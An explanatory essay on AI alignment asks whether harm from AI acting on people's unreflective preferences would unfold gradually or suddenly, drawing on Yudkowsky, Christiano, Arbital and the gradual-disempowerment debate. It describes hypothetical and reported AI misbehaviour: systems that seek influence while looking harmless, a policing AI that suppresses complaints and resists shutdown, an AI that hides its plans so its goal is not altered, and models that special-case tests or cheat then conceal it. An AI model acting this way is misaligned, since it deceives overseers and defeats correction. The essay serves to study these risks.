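# How quickly and visibly failures from acting on people's unreflective preferences would unfold

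## What does it mean for an AI to act on what people want now?

An AI system that works on people's behalf needs some standard for what those people want. The simplest standard is their current, unreflective preferences, meaning what they want, choose or ask for now, before further information or thought. A more demanding standard is what they would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more the people they wish to be. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, call this extrapolated volition. The two standards often agree, but when they differ, a system that follows current preferences will produce some results that people would reject on reflection. Some researchers expect the harm from such failures to build up slowly and leave time for correction, while others expect good results up to some level of capability and then an abrupt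 collapse.

The question has some practical importance because current training methods use people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they preferred. The position paper *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) calls this the dominant technique and objects to it, arguing that human preferences, even coherent and legitimate ones, often drive societies towards dysfunction. It proposes a minimum standard based on what people aspire to when they think about the AI they would like to meet, such as one that is accurate rather than flattering.

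An unreflective preference is not necessarily foolish, but it is often one that the person has not finished working out. As *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) points out, people rarely have fully formed preferences in advance. They form a preference in a new situation by reflecting, and they state steadier ones after someone has asked them to consider the trade-offs.

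### Decision and volition

The standard example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an early attempt to say what a very powerful AI should do. Fred faces two boxes, A and B, one of which holds a diamond. He guesses that it is in A and asks for A, but it is in B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. A helper who knows where the diamond is could tell Fred, open both boxes and let him look, quietly move the diamond into A, or let him make the mistake and learn from it. Yudkowsky rejects only the attitude that there is no problem because Fred chose A and got A.

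He describes what is wrong with that attitude in four ways. Fred will be disappointed when he opens the box. He will predictably look back and wish he had chosen differently. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along. And he would have chosen B if he had known one fact. All four descriptions pick out the same box, so Fred's case is easy. They may no longer do so once a helper can change Fred as well as the boxes. A persuasive enough helper could give Fred the empty box A and leave him delighted, with no disappointment or regret, although he would still have picked B if he had known the facts. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) develops this worry. People hold preferences at several levels and over several time spans, and their dealings with an AI help to construct those preferences. What someone wants at one moment can therefore misrepresent their longer-term commitments. Satisfied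 preferences alone also can't show whether a system has respected people or taught them to want what it supplies.

Extrapolation can also involve much more than supplying one missing fact. Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what Fred would want the code of a safe AI to look like. Fred would need years of education to answer, and might become a very different person along the way. Yudkowsky uses "distance" to describe how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present person and how firm the steps of the extrapolation were. At short distance, Fred would agree as soon as someone explained the wish to him. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious in hindsight. At long distance, he would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky calls the person's actual decision "ground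 zero", and an AI that acts on current preferences stays at or very near that point.

Two further quantities, spread and muddle, measure how far we can trust an extrapolation. Spread is unpredictability, since the same person might develop in several directions. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want a banana if he had one but would complain if he had none.

*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article on the alignment reference site Arbital, describes three ways to extrapolate what a person wants. The first is to imagine that they knew more. If a friend asks for orange juice and the refrigerator holds only lemonade, you bring the lemonade because you imagine the friend knowing what you know. The second is to imagine that they had heard more arguments. Someone bent on revenge might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to societies.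 The third is to imagine that they understood themselves better. A person who campaigns against green shoes out of supposed goodwill might stop on seeing how much of the motive was bitterness towards the people who wear them.

Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* sets out the theory that what is right is what such extrapolation would arrive at. A separate proposal is to build an AI that computes the extrapolated wishes of all humanity and acts where they agree. Someone can judge results by what people would want on reflection and still think it reckless to build a machine that acts on its own estimate of those wants. The proposal's supporters are wary too. Arbital describes it as far too hard for a first attempt and recommends starting with an AI that carries out limited tasks.

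### How far should a helper extrapolate?

Yudkowsky does not want people to treat one another as he would have the AI treat Fred. He thinks a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at guessing each other's deeper wishes and too fond of interfering in other lives "for their own good". If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should accept his decision.

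Yudkowsky then gives Fred a genie, which tries to explain why Fred's wish is dangerous. Fred indignantly tells it to stop the backtalk and follow orders, and the genie grants the wish. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between killing Fred this way and shooting him. The genie neither deceived nor overruled Fred, which should be enough under the rule for friends, but favours between friends are seldom fatal. A warning also helps only a person who takes it in, and Fred's preference was as unreflective after the warning as before it.

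OpenAI's current policy partly resembles a genie that warns people before granting their wishes. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announced a revision of the company's public description of how its models should behave, and asked that models understand human intentions and values as well as specific instructions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the relevant passage in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). A model that only follows instructions literally, or that aims at immediate approval, fails in the cases its users did not foresee, while a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency. So if a user is about to send an angry email, the model may mention that they could regret it and help them think, but it should not act as if they had already made the choice it predicts. Mowshowitz says more bluntly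 that the AI should warn people that they are being idiots and then let them be idiots.

This seems right for an email but would not be for a lethal wish, and there OpenAI doesn't rely on warnings alone. It also asks its models to minimize harm and keeps some fixed prohibitions. The awkward cases lie in between. Mowshowitz discusses a user who tells the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and later asks for a lava cake. Under OpenAI's rule, the model checks first and orders the cake if the user explicitly overrides the earlier instruction. Mowshowitz would let people bind themselves more tightly. OpenAI's guidance describes an aim, and the company said that its current models do not yet fully reflect it, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

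The fullest case against extrapolation is *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010), by Ben Goertzel, who works on building general AI. It starts from another of Yudkowsky's stories, in which Fred has decided to kill Steve and says he is protecting others. He actually hates Steve, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified at himself if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the killing. Goertzel applies the same reasoning to a marriage. Fred now wants to marry Susie because she reminds him of his mother, but he disapproves of marrying for sex appeal, and a more mature Fred would repudiate the match. Few people would want an AI to call off the wedding. Since the two stories have the same structure, some of readers' comfort with the conclusion about Steve must come from their existing views on murder rather than from trust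 in extrapolation.

Goertzel also has technical doubts. An inconsistent Fred could grow into many different Freds. Somebody has to choose how to average them, and changing one weighting could decide whether Fred "really" wants to marry Susie. Goertzel also reports experiments with a probabilistic reasoning program that started from inconsistent beliefs and repaired them one at a time. It sometimes ended up very far from where it began, even when a consistent set of beliefs was close by. He admits this is only an analogy, but it suggests that step-by-step improvement can end up further from the starting point than it needs to.

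Goertzel's alternative searches for a single set of goals and beliefs that scores well on logical consistency, compactness, average similarity to the sets people actually hold, and evidence for its beliefs. This differs from obeying raw wants, because the evidence and consistency requirements would already exclude many of them. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) compare this method with Yudkowsky's using the example of Bob, who often longs to kill all Martians but aspires to be nonviolent. Yudkowsky's method rejects the killing because of Bob's aspiration, while Goertzel's rejects it because the wish is presumably rare and fits badly with the rest of what humanity values. If most people shared the wish, the similarity score would favor keeping it. Goertzel and Pitt later preferred the name Coherent Blended Volition, because readers had taken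 the original for a plain average.

Goertzel accepts that his method would probably inherit more of humanity's bad side. He thinks the tradeoff is worthwhile because growing out of one's illusions is part of being human, and a system that summarizes people as they are can change along with them. But people can learn from living with the results of a mistaken want only if those results arrive slowly enough and stay mild enough for them to change course. Whether an AI can safely act on present preferences therefore depends partly on how quickly and visibly the failures unfold.

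### Two ways for a wish to go wrong

Discussions of "giving people what they ask for" often run together two failures that have different causes and that provoke objections at different times.

A regretted wish is one where people get what they wanted but would reject it after learning more or thinking longer. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) warn of this in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. They observe that technology can easily serve people's short-term interest to their long-term detriment, as with media built to maximize engagement. They accept reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the same help could be a disservice to someone who has said they want to get better at programming.

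In a misfired wish, the system does what someone literally asked for, but in a way that nobody wanted even at the time. Askell and colleagues give a small example. A user asks a model to edit a program so that its tests stop failing, and the model writes code that treats the tests as special cases to force them to pass. The user would object without needing time to reflect. Yudkowsky imagines a far larger failure of this kind, in which an AI that learned its goal from the task of making humans smile fills the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

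The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who had proposed teaching machines to recognize human happiness, answered that a superintelligence would read human expressions better than people do and would not be fooled by molecular smiley faces. Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* that telling two pictures apart is trivial, but settling which new pictures count as a "smile" is hard when given only a set of training examples. A system could recognize that a molecular face is not a person and still have a goal that counts it as a smile. Greater capability should therefore remove failures caused by misunderstanding, but not necessarily those caused by a goal that includes or excludes the wrong things.

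Engineers seldom train a system directly on what people want. They use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people really value, such as clicks, ratings or reported satisfaction. True value is the standard by which people finally judge an outcome, which here means what they would endorse on reflection. Current preferences lie between the proxy and true value. A misfire happens when the proxy diverges from current preferences, as when clicks go up but users are annoyed. A regretted wish happens when current preferences diverge from true value, so that users are pleased at first but later wish they had been given something else. A single product can have both problems. They are also harder to tell apart when very little information would change what someone wants. Arbital describes a person who asks for orange juice without knowing that it is poisoned. They get what they asked for, but a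 one-sentence warning would have changed the request.

Arguments about the pace of failure mostly apply more to either misfires or regretted wishes. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano's gradual scenario, in which society gets ever better at pursuing what it can measure, is largely about regretted wishes, though some of its proxies also misfire. Edge instantiation, the tendency of the highest-scoring way to meet a stated goal to be an extreme that nobody had in mind, produces misfires. Mathematical work on over-optimization, which means pushing a proxy past the point where further gains stop raising true value or begin to lower it, applies to both, because current preferences are an imperfect proxy for reflective ones. Experiments in which AI systems game their scores mostly show misfires, since the experimenter can usually see at once that the result is wrong. Evidence from social media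 feeds and flattering chatbots bears more on regretted wishes.

A system that deliberately hides aims of its own is a separate problem, because it is not carrying out anyone's wishes, even badly.

### Speed, visibility and correctability

Speed is how fast true value falls once the harm has begun. It depends on how quickly capability grows as well as how sharply harm increases with capability. If capability rises gradually over a decade, people may cross a dangerous threshold slowly enough to notice the first signs. If a company replaces a weak model with a much stronger one overnight, the harm will seem to jump even if it increases smoothly with capability.

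Visibility refers to the detection lag, which is the time between when a harm starts and when people who can act on it recognize it as harm. People can see an outcome without recognizing it as harm. When they get something they will later regret wanting, everyone may see the result every day and like it, so nobody makes the complaints that would normally reveal a problem.

A failure is correctable if people can detect it and reverse it before its effects become permanent. This requires D + R < P, where D is the detection lag, R is the time a reversal takes, and P is the time from the start of the harm until its effects become permanent. Slow harm usually makes P longer, which is why people are optimistic about gradual failure, but it can also make D longer.

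Everyday life has examples of most combinations of speed, visibility and reversibility. Someone who plays loud music through headphones every day loses hearing over years and notices only when conversation in a crowded room becomes difficult. That harm is slow, hidden and permanent. Credit card debt also grows slowly, but every monthly statement shows the balance. Deleting the wrong folder does sudden and obvious damage, but a backup from the night before can undo it in a few minutes. Sending an angry email to the whole office also does sudden and obvious damage, but the email can't be taken back.

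Extrapolation is partly an attempt to eliminate the detection lag by predicting people's regret before the AI acts. As Yudkowsky put it, "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". Where people's extrapolated wishes prove too chaotic to predict, he wanted the young system to stop guessing and call a programmer or shut down, so that the attempt would fail "visibly and safely". Askell and colleagues instead emphasise correction by people. They ask Claude, for now, to rank not undermining human oversight above even its broader ethical judgement, because training is imperfect and any given model may have mistaken values that people need to find and fix before they spread.

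## Why might the failure be gradual, and for how long could it be corrected?

People can correct an AI's mistakes only while they can tell what is going wrong and have the power to change it. The first part of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is the best-known account of how they might slowly lose both. Christiano offers it as an alternative to the stock picture of a malicious machine that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone else. He assumes that AI spreads widely through the economy and that nobody has solved "intent alignment", the problem of getting an AI to try to do what its operators want. If AI improved fast enough, he would expect something closer to the stock picture, with the same basic problems playing out inside one laboratory.

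### From measurable goals to lost influence

The argument starts with trial and error, which works well when results come quickly and are easy to measure. For example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob and search for whatever shifts his vote. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is much harder. No quick test shows whether that help succeeded, so the helper has to understand why it should work. Christiano draws the same contrast between reported life satisfaction and a good life, and between wealth on paper and real control over resources.

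Institutions already tend to favor goals that are easy to measure over those that are harder to measure. Machine learning strengthens this tendency because it can try an enormous number of strategies and keep whatever scores well. People now steer society largely by thinking and talking about the future they want, and Christiano expects this reasoning to become increasingly weak compared with methods refined by trial and error.

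Policing can illustrate how the failure develops. Christiano describes the first and last stages of this example, and the middle stages come from his general argument. A city wants its people to be safe, but safety is hard to measure, so it gives its policing systems the proxy goal of few complaints and a high reported sense of security. At first the proxy works, since preventing burglaries is a good way to reduce complaints about burglary. As the systems improve, they find other ways to reduce complaints. Christiano expects them eventually to hide police failures, suppress complaints and manipulate citizens into feeling safe.

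The city will notice some of this and respond, perhaps by adding an independent survey of victims or forbidding the police to discourage complaints. Christiano thinks such repairs will work "for a while". But the system keeps getting more complicated, and finding the next loophole eventually becomes too hard for unaided people, so the city gives that job to AI as well. An auditing system needs its own target, perhaps the number of irregularities it finds, which is another proxy even if it covers a longer period. By the last stage, any attempt to rebuild the whole arrangement will make the numbers worse, so the many systems that optimize them will work against it.

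Police departments have already been through the early stages of this kind of failure. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) discusses CompStat, a system that American departments use to track crime and police activity, and that affects officers' pay and promotion. It initially made cities much safer, but it also led to widespread misreporting. In one year New York's reported crime was down 80%, but officers in interviews put the fall at only about 40%.

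People eventually caught the misreporting. Clarke doubts that they would catch machine-learning systems so easily, because it is hard to tell why these systems do what they do. Another alignment researcher, Rohin Shah, replied that a trained network is easier to inspect than a human brain, so replacing individual officers with AI need not make a department harder to understand. Clarke accepted this, but said a department of AIs might be structured differently from a human one, and competition could favour a structure that outsiders find harder to follow.

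In Christiano's scenario, the decline is slow and people can correct its early stages, but there may never be a moment when they agree that things have gone badly wrong. Many people would vaguely sense a problem, but their pushes for reform would mostly be badly aimed. Intellectuals would disagree in good faith, because people really would be getting richer for a while and the forces taking control away from them would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Some states might slow down, but they would soon fall behind economically and militarily. Eventually people would lose any real ability to influence their society's direction.

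A slow decline gives people more time before the effects become permanent, but in Christiano's story they may never detect the harm, because the systems are improving the same figures people would use to detect it. A reversal also takes longer the later it starts, since the system to be dismantled grows more complicated every year. The scenario therefore doesn't support the idea that a gradual failure is safe.

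The decline may not stay gradual. Part II of Christiano's post is about systems that come to seek influence for its own sake. Training can't easily weed them out, because performing well in training is also a good way to gain influence. Early on they make themselves useful and look harmless, and people rely on them more and more. Eventually society could not recover if many automated systems failed together. The influence-seeking systems then have more to gain from a breakdown than from good behaviour, and a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack could set off a rapid chain of failures. Christiano also describes a quiet version, in which military leaders give an order one day and nothing happens. The cause is different from the one in Part I, but people's growing dependence on AI in Part I would make the sudden break in Part II impossible to recover from.

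### Would people not simply fix the proxies?

Later in 2019, the pseudonymous forum writer Grue_Slinky raised three objections in *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, without claiming that any was decisive. The first is historical. Grue_Slinky thinks people usually try a new method on everything, quickly notice where it gives silly answers, and stop using it there without much harm. For example, in the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical method for finding the best solution to a wide class of planning problems. He used it to plan his own diet and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer selected. Its first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig struck vinegar off the list, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he settled for a common-sense diet.

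Readers replied that Dantzig's computer only made recommendations, which he could ignore. The systems in Christiano's story act with some independence, and their mistakes would be subtler than recommending 500 gallons of vinegar. Clarke also takes the story to assume that AI runs a very large fraction of the economy, which no earlier algorithm did.

The vinegar recommendation was also the easiest sort of mistake to catch, because nobody needed to reflect before objecting to it. If the computer had instead recommended food that Dantzig loved and that slowly ruined his health, he would probably have praised the program. The history of algorithms is fairly good evidence that people fix results they clearly didn't want, but much weaker evidence about how they deal with wishes they would only regret later.

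The second objection is that machine learning was already widely used by the end of the 2010s, yet Grue_Slinky saw no particular sign of the decline. One reply was that AI still had very little economic effect, and that the difficulty of making algorithms fair was an early sign, since nobody can measure fairness well. Others thought social media feeds already fitted the description. The objection was reasonable in 2019, but the world had hardly reached the stage at which the story predicts such evidence.

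The third objection seems to me the hardest to dismiss, so it deserves a careful statement.

Grue_Slinky asked why measurability should be singled out, since machine learning had other weaknesses at the time, such as its need for huge datasets and its poor causal reasoning. He suspected that someone could write an equally worrying story about each of them. Someone replied that the other weaknesses would probably fade as the technology improved, while this one was the most likely to last. But the same person also expected AI to learn to do what people mean rather than what they measure. If it does, the premise of most of Part I no longer holds, and the remaining danger is that people will mean something they would later reject.

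### What would make the loss permanent?

Clarke worried that the original story doesn't explain why people could not take their influence back. He proposes five mechanisms, the first of which is a collective action problem. A police chief who sees that a predictive algorithm is unfair may keep it anyway, because dropping it would probably raise the department's reported crime and damage the chief's career. The second is regulatory capture, in which people lobby against restrictions on systems they profit from. The third is ambiguity about whether things are going badly. Defenders of the systems can point to rising figures, while critics may have only a vague sense that life could be better.

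These three mechanisms would delay a correction, but people might still make one late and with some losses. Clarke's other two mechanisms could prevent it altogether. One is dependency. In his example, if research showed that using electricity would eventually make the future worse, people would look for ways to modify the grid and try to refute the research, but they would be unlikely to give electricity up. With AI, they might also have lost the skills to go back, since a society with AI doctors and lawyers would probably save money by closing most of its medical and law schools.

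The last mechanism is opposition from the systems. Switching off a system that keeps complaints low will make them rise, so a system that pursues low complaints has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. How far it would go depends on how general it is. A narrow policing system that tries to minimize complaints by the end of each day might offer better protection to people who don't file any. A more general one might divide reformers' attention or cut funding for research on better goals. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, expects strong pressure towards general systems, because those that can make long-term plans in the real world bring large economic and military returns. Shah also considers dependency and opposition the main reasons to expect permanence.

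The closest precedent Clarke finds is the colonization of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. Trade with the British made them better off at first, and each tribe had good reason to want guns because tribes without them suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. About 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. In 1848 the British bought over 30% of the country for around NZ$225,000 in today's money. Once established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and waged war, and by 1872 they had a great deal of control over the country's future. The process took about a century, and much of it was visible as it happened.

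Clarke calls such precedents far from decisive and suggests also looking for cases where the same mechanisms did not lead to a permanent loss. This matters a good deal because he chose his examples because the loss did occur. The British also had their own interests from the start, so they are a better model for the influence-seekers of Part II than for software that counts complaints.

It is also unclear how bad the final state would be. Clarke's possibilities range from humans slowly dying out to a world better than today's, in which people live well but have little say over the long-term future. He thinks Christiano had something like the latter in mind. Donald Hobson, commenting on Clarke's post, expects that most goals that are easy to measure would lead to something like Yudkowsky's molecular smiley faces if a system pursued them hard enough. He sees no sharp line between a policing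 AI that improves education and one that rewires people's brains to make them obey the law. But he allows that things could go wrong in Christiano's slower way for decades before reaching that extreme.

### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence even without a badly chosen proxy. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they depend on human work and thought. A government has a reason to look after citizens whose labour it needs, and a culture that left its members unable to work would not last long. As AI replaces human labour, these pressures weaken. The losses can also reinforce one another, since people with less economic power are less able to defend their political position.

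The computer scientist David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, defended this thesis in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in August 2025. He thinks people could lose control in this way even if every AI did exactly what it was told. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly describes the loss as a build-up of many local, often rational decisions to delegate, which may leave humanity unable to set or achieve its own goals.

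*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing meaningful influence and permanently lacking any realistic means of getting it back. Delegation alone does not meet this definition, because people routinely hand over decisions while keeping the ability to change the objectives, the rules and who is in charge. How much work AI does therefore matters less than whether people can still take that work back, and they could lose that ability without any visible event.

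Tom Davidson made the case for optimism in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Even if nobody earns wages, he argues, some people will own capital, and AI can invest it for them. A small group will probably hold most of the power, which is bad but does not disempower everyone. He also expects culture to correct itself to some extent, because people who let AI exploit their weaknesses will visibly do badly and others will copy those who flourish. Above all, he thinks the process will be gradual enough for people to understand it as it unfolds and respond then, with help from powerful AI. He therefore suggests leaving most work on the problem until later.

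Kulveit answered that property and taxation depend on a state that enforces them, so Davidson's safeguards rely more on the state just as it needs its citizens less. He also objected to treating consumers' preferences as fixed, because culture largely creates them, and whoever produces most of the culture can shape what people demand from it. He gave British customs as an example of nominal power without real power, since officials still collect them in the king's name although the king now has little say over the money. Another participant replied that British kings did not lose their powers quietly. Charles I was executed, and Parliament's supporters later overthrew James II. A transfer of power that looks smooth over several centuries may have included years of very abrupt change.

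Jedlička (2026) makes a broader version of this point in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objecting that the gradual scenarios include feedback that worsens the decline but leave out feedback that would slow it. People organize against technologies that harm them. The Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Today's affected workers are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize. Europe, China and the United States also have very different institutions, so they may not follow the same path. Jedlička expects the course of events to branch, reverse or shift suddenly.

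This is a good reason to doubt that the failure would unfold smoothly, but a weaker reason to expect that people would correct it. Jedlička himself notes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and Christiano had already allowed for popular movements that fail. The Luddites also knew what they were losing, and losing a job is an obvious reason to resist. People who enjoy what an AI gives them may have no such reason until much later.

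### Unreflective wants and competition

People in this debate often conflate two causes of decline. The first is that people get what they want now but would reject on reflection. The second is that competition pushes people into choices they may dislike even at the time. An AI that gave wiser advice might address the first but do little about the second.

In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that the problem should not be existential if each AI is truly aligned with the person it serves. He argued that people would ask their AIs what was going to happen, the AIs would warn them, and they would do something else. Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, found this partly convincing but countered with what he calls a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which holds that if people lack wisdom, an AI that simply satisfies their preferences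 will not create it.

If someone's immediate preference is to avoid causing trouble, or not to think too hard about a cherished belief, an AI that respects it is still doing what the person wants, even if the person ends up miserable or dead. Byrnes concludes that a bad outcome does not prove that the AI disobeyed. People's preferences conflict, especially between the present and the future, and an AI can influence which one they act on by making one consequence of a choice more vivid than another.

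Developers could instead build an AI that gives more weight to preferences people would endorse on reflection. Byrnes thinks this might be good, but the wisdom would then come from the developers, and people who are not yet wise would still decide whether to build or use such an AI. The AI would also change its users on purpose. He worries that, to the extent that this takes control away from users, the developers have to get it right the first time. Such an AI might therefore prevent slow harm that people would come to regret, but make mistakes in extrapolating their preferences harder to correct.

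Another participant suggested that the damage might be limited, because people who do listen to good advice would keep their share of influence. If only 1% listened, human control over the future might shrink a hundredfold, but only once. Byrnes replied that some problems can be solved only if almost everyone chooses well. If half of the relevant decision-makers let their AIs negotiate an end to a race to weaken AI oversight and the other half short-sightedly refuse, the race continues, which is a problem for the far-sighted half too.

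The argument from competition applies even if no one is short-sighted. One of the paper's authors argued in the same discussion that organizations will struggle even to wait for human judgement, because if AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, a company that gives people hours or weeks to think will lose to one that doesn't. Greenblatt answered that powerful people want to keep their power for selfish reasons, and can ask for advice on how to do so without coordinating with anyone. He accepts that rivalry wastes resources and that some people may grab far too much, but he does not see why control would pass from humans to something else.

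Kulveit responded that Greenblatt overestimates how much control leaders have even now. Prime ministers and chief executives often serve their institutions more than they direct them, and he expects the most important AIs to serve institutions too. He imagines a polite, law-abiding AI that tells its user that humanity is losing control and that only a massive reform of government would help. It then says it cannot advise on this because government-aligned systems are supervising it, and offers mental health advice instead.

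Neither side has settled how strong the competitive pressure would be. Davidson guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power despite solved alignment are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Part of the disagreement is about what "solved" means. Kulveit takes it to mean that an AI does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He concedes that if "aligned" meant carrying out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, his scenario would depend on misalignment.

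The two causes also differ in how a correction would fail. When rivalry drives the decline, people may see the harm early and still be unable to stop, as with climate change, so most of the delay comes from trying to reverse course. When unreflective wants drive it, people might be able to stop quite easily if they noticed the harm, but they may not notice because the systems that harm them also please them. Davidson relies on this when he makes his best case for the paper he criticizes. In that story, customers prefer AI that flatters them and their political side, companies stop offering truthful AI because it makes them look bad, and nobody hears the warning. He found the story more convincing than he had expected, but he still doubts it because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, that truthfulness may carry over to other subjects, and the companies' own employees have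 strong reasons to want honest models.

Competition can also impose some people's preferences on everyone else. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AIs that work alone. Some of those teams may win because they are faster or more capable, even though their work departs from the values that people working without AI would express. A worker who let an assistant take over for convenience might later regret it and want to go back, but by then they could lose their job for working the old way.

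## Why might the failure be sudden once a system is capable enough?

In the gradual accounts, results get worse as systems get better at their targets, so people have a trend they could notice. Yudkowsky has long argued that there may be no such trend. An AI could please everyone while it is weak and then cause a disaster once it can do more, even though nobody has changed its goal. He calls this a context disaster. It happens when the option that best satisfies the goal is good while the system is weak and has few options, but terrible once it is strong and has many.

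### The AI that makes people smile

Arbital's *Context disaster* explains the idea with a deliberately oversimplified fable. Some programmers want an AI that makes people happy, so they train it to produce smiles. The young AI can make people smile only by doing its assigned tasks well, which is what the programmers hoped for. Later it controls some simple robots and discovers that tickling people also produces smiles. After an incident, the programmers alter its goal so that it no longer pursues smiles by tickling people.

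The AI then gets better at modelling people, reads Wikipedia and learns about heroin, which would make people extremely happy by its definition of happiness. It remembers the tickling incident and predicts that the programmers would alter its goal again, so it gives nobody heroin and behaves as reassuringly as it can. This strategic concealment makes testing much harder. Eventually it turns every galaxy it can reach into tiny molecular computers that implement whatever meets its definition of happiness with the fewest resources. These computers are so simple that they have no experiences.

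Most of the fable is about misfires, since anyone would immediately object to the tickling or the galaxies. Heroin is closer to a regretted wish. People who have taken it may well ask for more, and a system that used their requests as its standard would count this as success.

Arbital also gives a mathematical version, which is easier to follow in simplified notation. Let V be the true value of an outcome, and let V = 0 stand for not running the AI at all. Let U be the score that the AI tries to maximize. While it is weak, it chooses from a small set of plans, and p₁ is the plan in that set with the highest U. Later it chooses from a larger set, where p₂ has the highest U. A context disaster is then

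V(p₁) > 0 and V(p₂) < 0.

Arbital uses expected values because nobody knows exactly how a plan will turn out. In the basic form of the problem, both the programmers and the AI expect p₁ to go well, so nobody is deceiving anyone. If the larger set of plans still includes all the earlier ones, the score U(p₂) is at least as high as U(p₁). Engineers who watched only the score would therefore see it hold steady or improve even as the disaster happened.

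However, the inequality compares only two moments. It shows that the result can go from good to bad while the goal stays the same, but not that this happens quickly.

Thinking more can do the same damage as having more options. Arbital gives the example of an AI that assigns higher probability to simpler theories of the universe. It behaves sensibly while it considers only ordinary theories. With more computing power, it also considers exotic theories in which the universe is vastly larger, and tiny probabilities of enormous effects begin to dominate its decisions.

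### Why the highest score tends to be an extreme

Yudkowsky, in *Edge instantiation*, explains why a wider choice of plans is more likely to produce bizarre results than merely different ones. A system built to maximize the number of smiling faces can make more of them by making each one smaller, so the plan with the most faces also has the tiniest ones. He credits the general point to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observed that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained ones to extreme values. For example, a system that maximized human safety would reduce human freedom to zero. A system that searches for the highest score will tend toward the extremes of whatever its instructions allow, so vague instructions are only part of the problem.

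Yudkowsky also considers whether asking for less would help. In his example, someone tells an AI to fill a cauldron, expecting it to add about four buckets of water, and it floods the workshop because more water scores higher. Suppose the owner changes the score to 1 for at least four buckets and 0 for anything less. The AI can still raise its probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron in case something goes wrong. The owner could instead tell it to accept any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999. A plan that floods the workshop would still meet that threshold, and some part of the system that ranks plans for another reason, such as saving disk space, might rank it highest.

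This last step is weaker than the others because it shows only that the system may flood the workshop, whereas the earlier versions give it a positive reason to. Yudkowsky's broader claim is also fairly modest, since he thinks the problem resists simple fixes but may be solvable.

### Why the problem returns after a patch

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines an Outcome Pump, a device with no mind that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner, who uses a wheelchair, has an elderly mother trapped in a burning building. He can't give the device instructions in English, so he tells it to favour outcomes in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The obvious response to a bad plan like this is to forbid it.

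If he had ruled out explosions, she might have fallen from a second-story window and broken her neck. That rule would block one route, but the device would still favour distance and give no weight to her survival. Adding her survival would not be enough, because the owner also cares about her health, her state of mind and, to a lesser extent, the family dog. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

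The cauldron's owner runs into the same problem when he forbids the AI to move more than 50 kilograms of material. The AI builds small machines that build more machines, and these flood the workshop. Arbital calls this the nearest unblocked strategy. Arbital adds that a system that needed patching in the first place is especially likely to find new loopholes once it becomes much smarter, because its developers fixed only the ones they had seen.

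*AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped found, argues that something similar already happens with language models. One user reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks, apologized when he caught it, and then cheated again in places harder to spot. The memo also says that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes answered as if it were Musk. The company eventually had to instruct it not to look up what Musk, xAI or Grok itself had said on controversial topics. MIRI argues that developers understand these systems too poorly to fix the root cause, so they patch local problems by trial and error.

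The report about Claude describes one user's experience with an old model, but it illustrates the mechanism well. It fits a slow failure at least as well as a sudden one, because the cheating returned at about the same scale in a less visible form. The cheating would therefore take longer to detect, but it wouldn't cause an abrupt loss.

### How the spacing of options sets the speed

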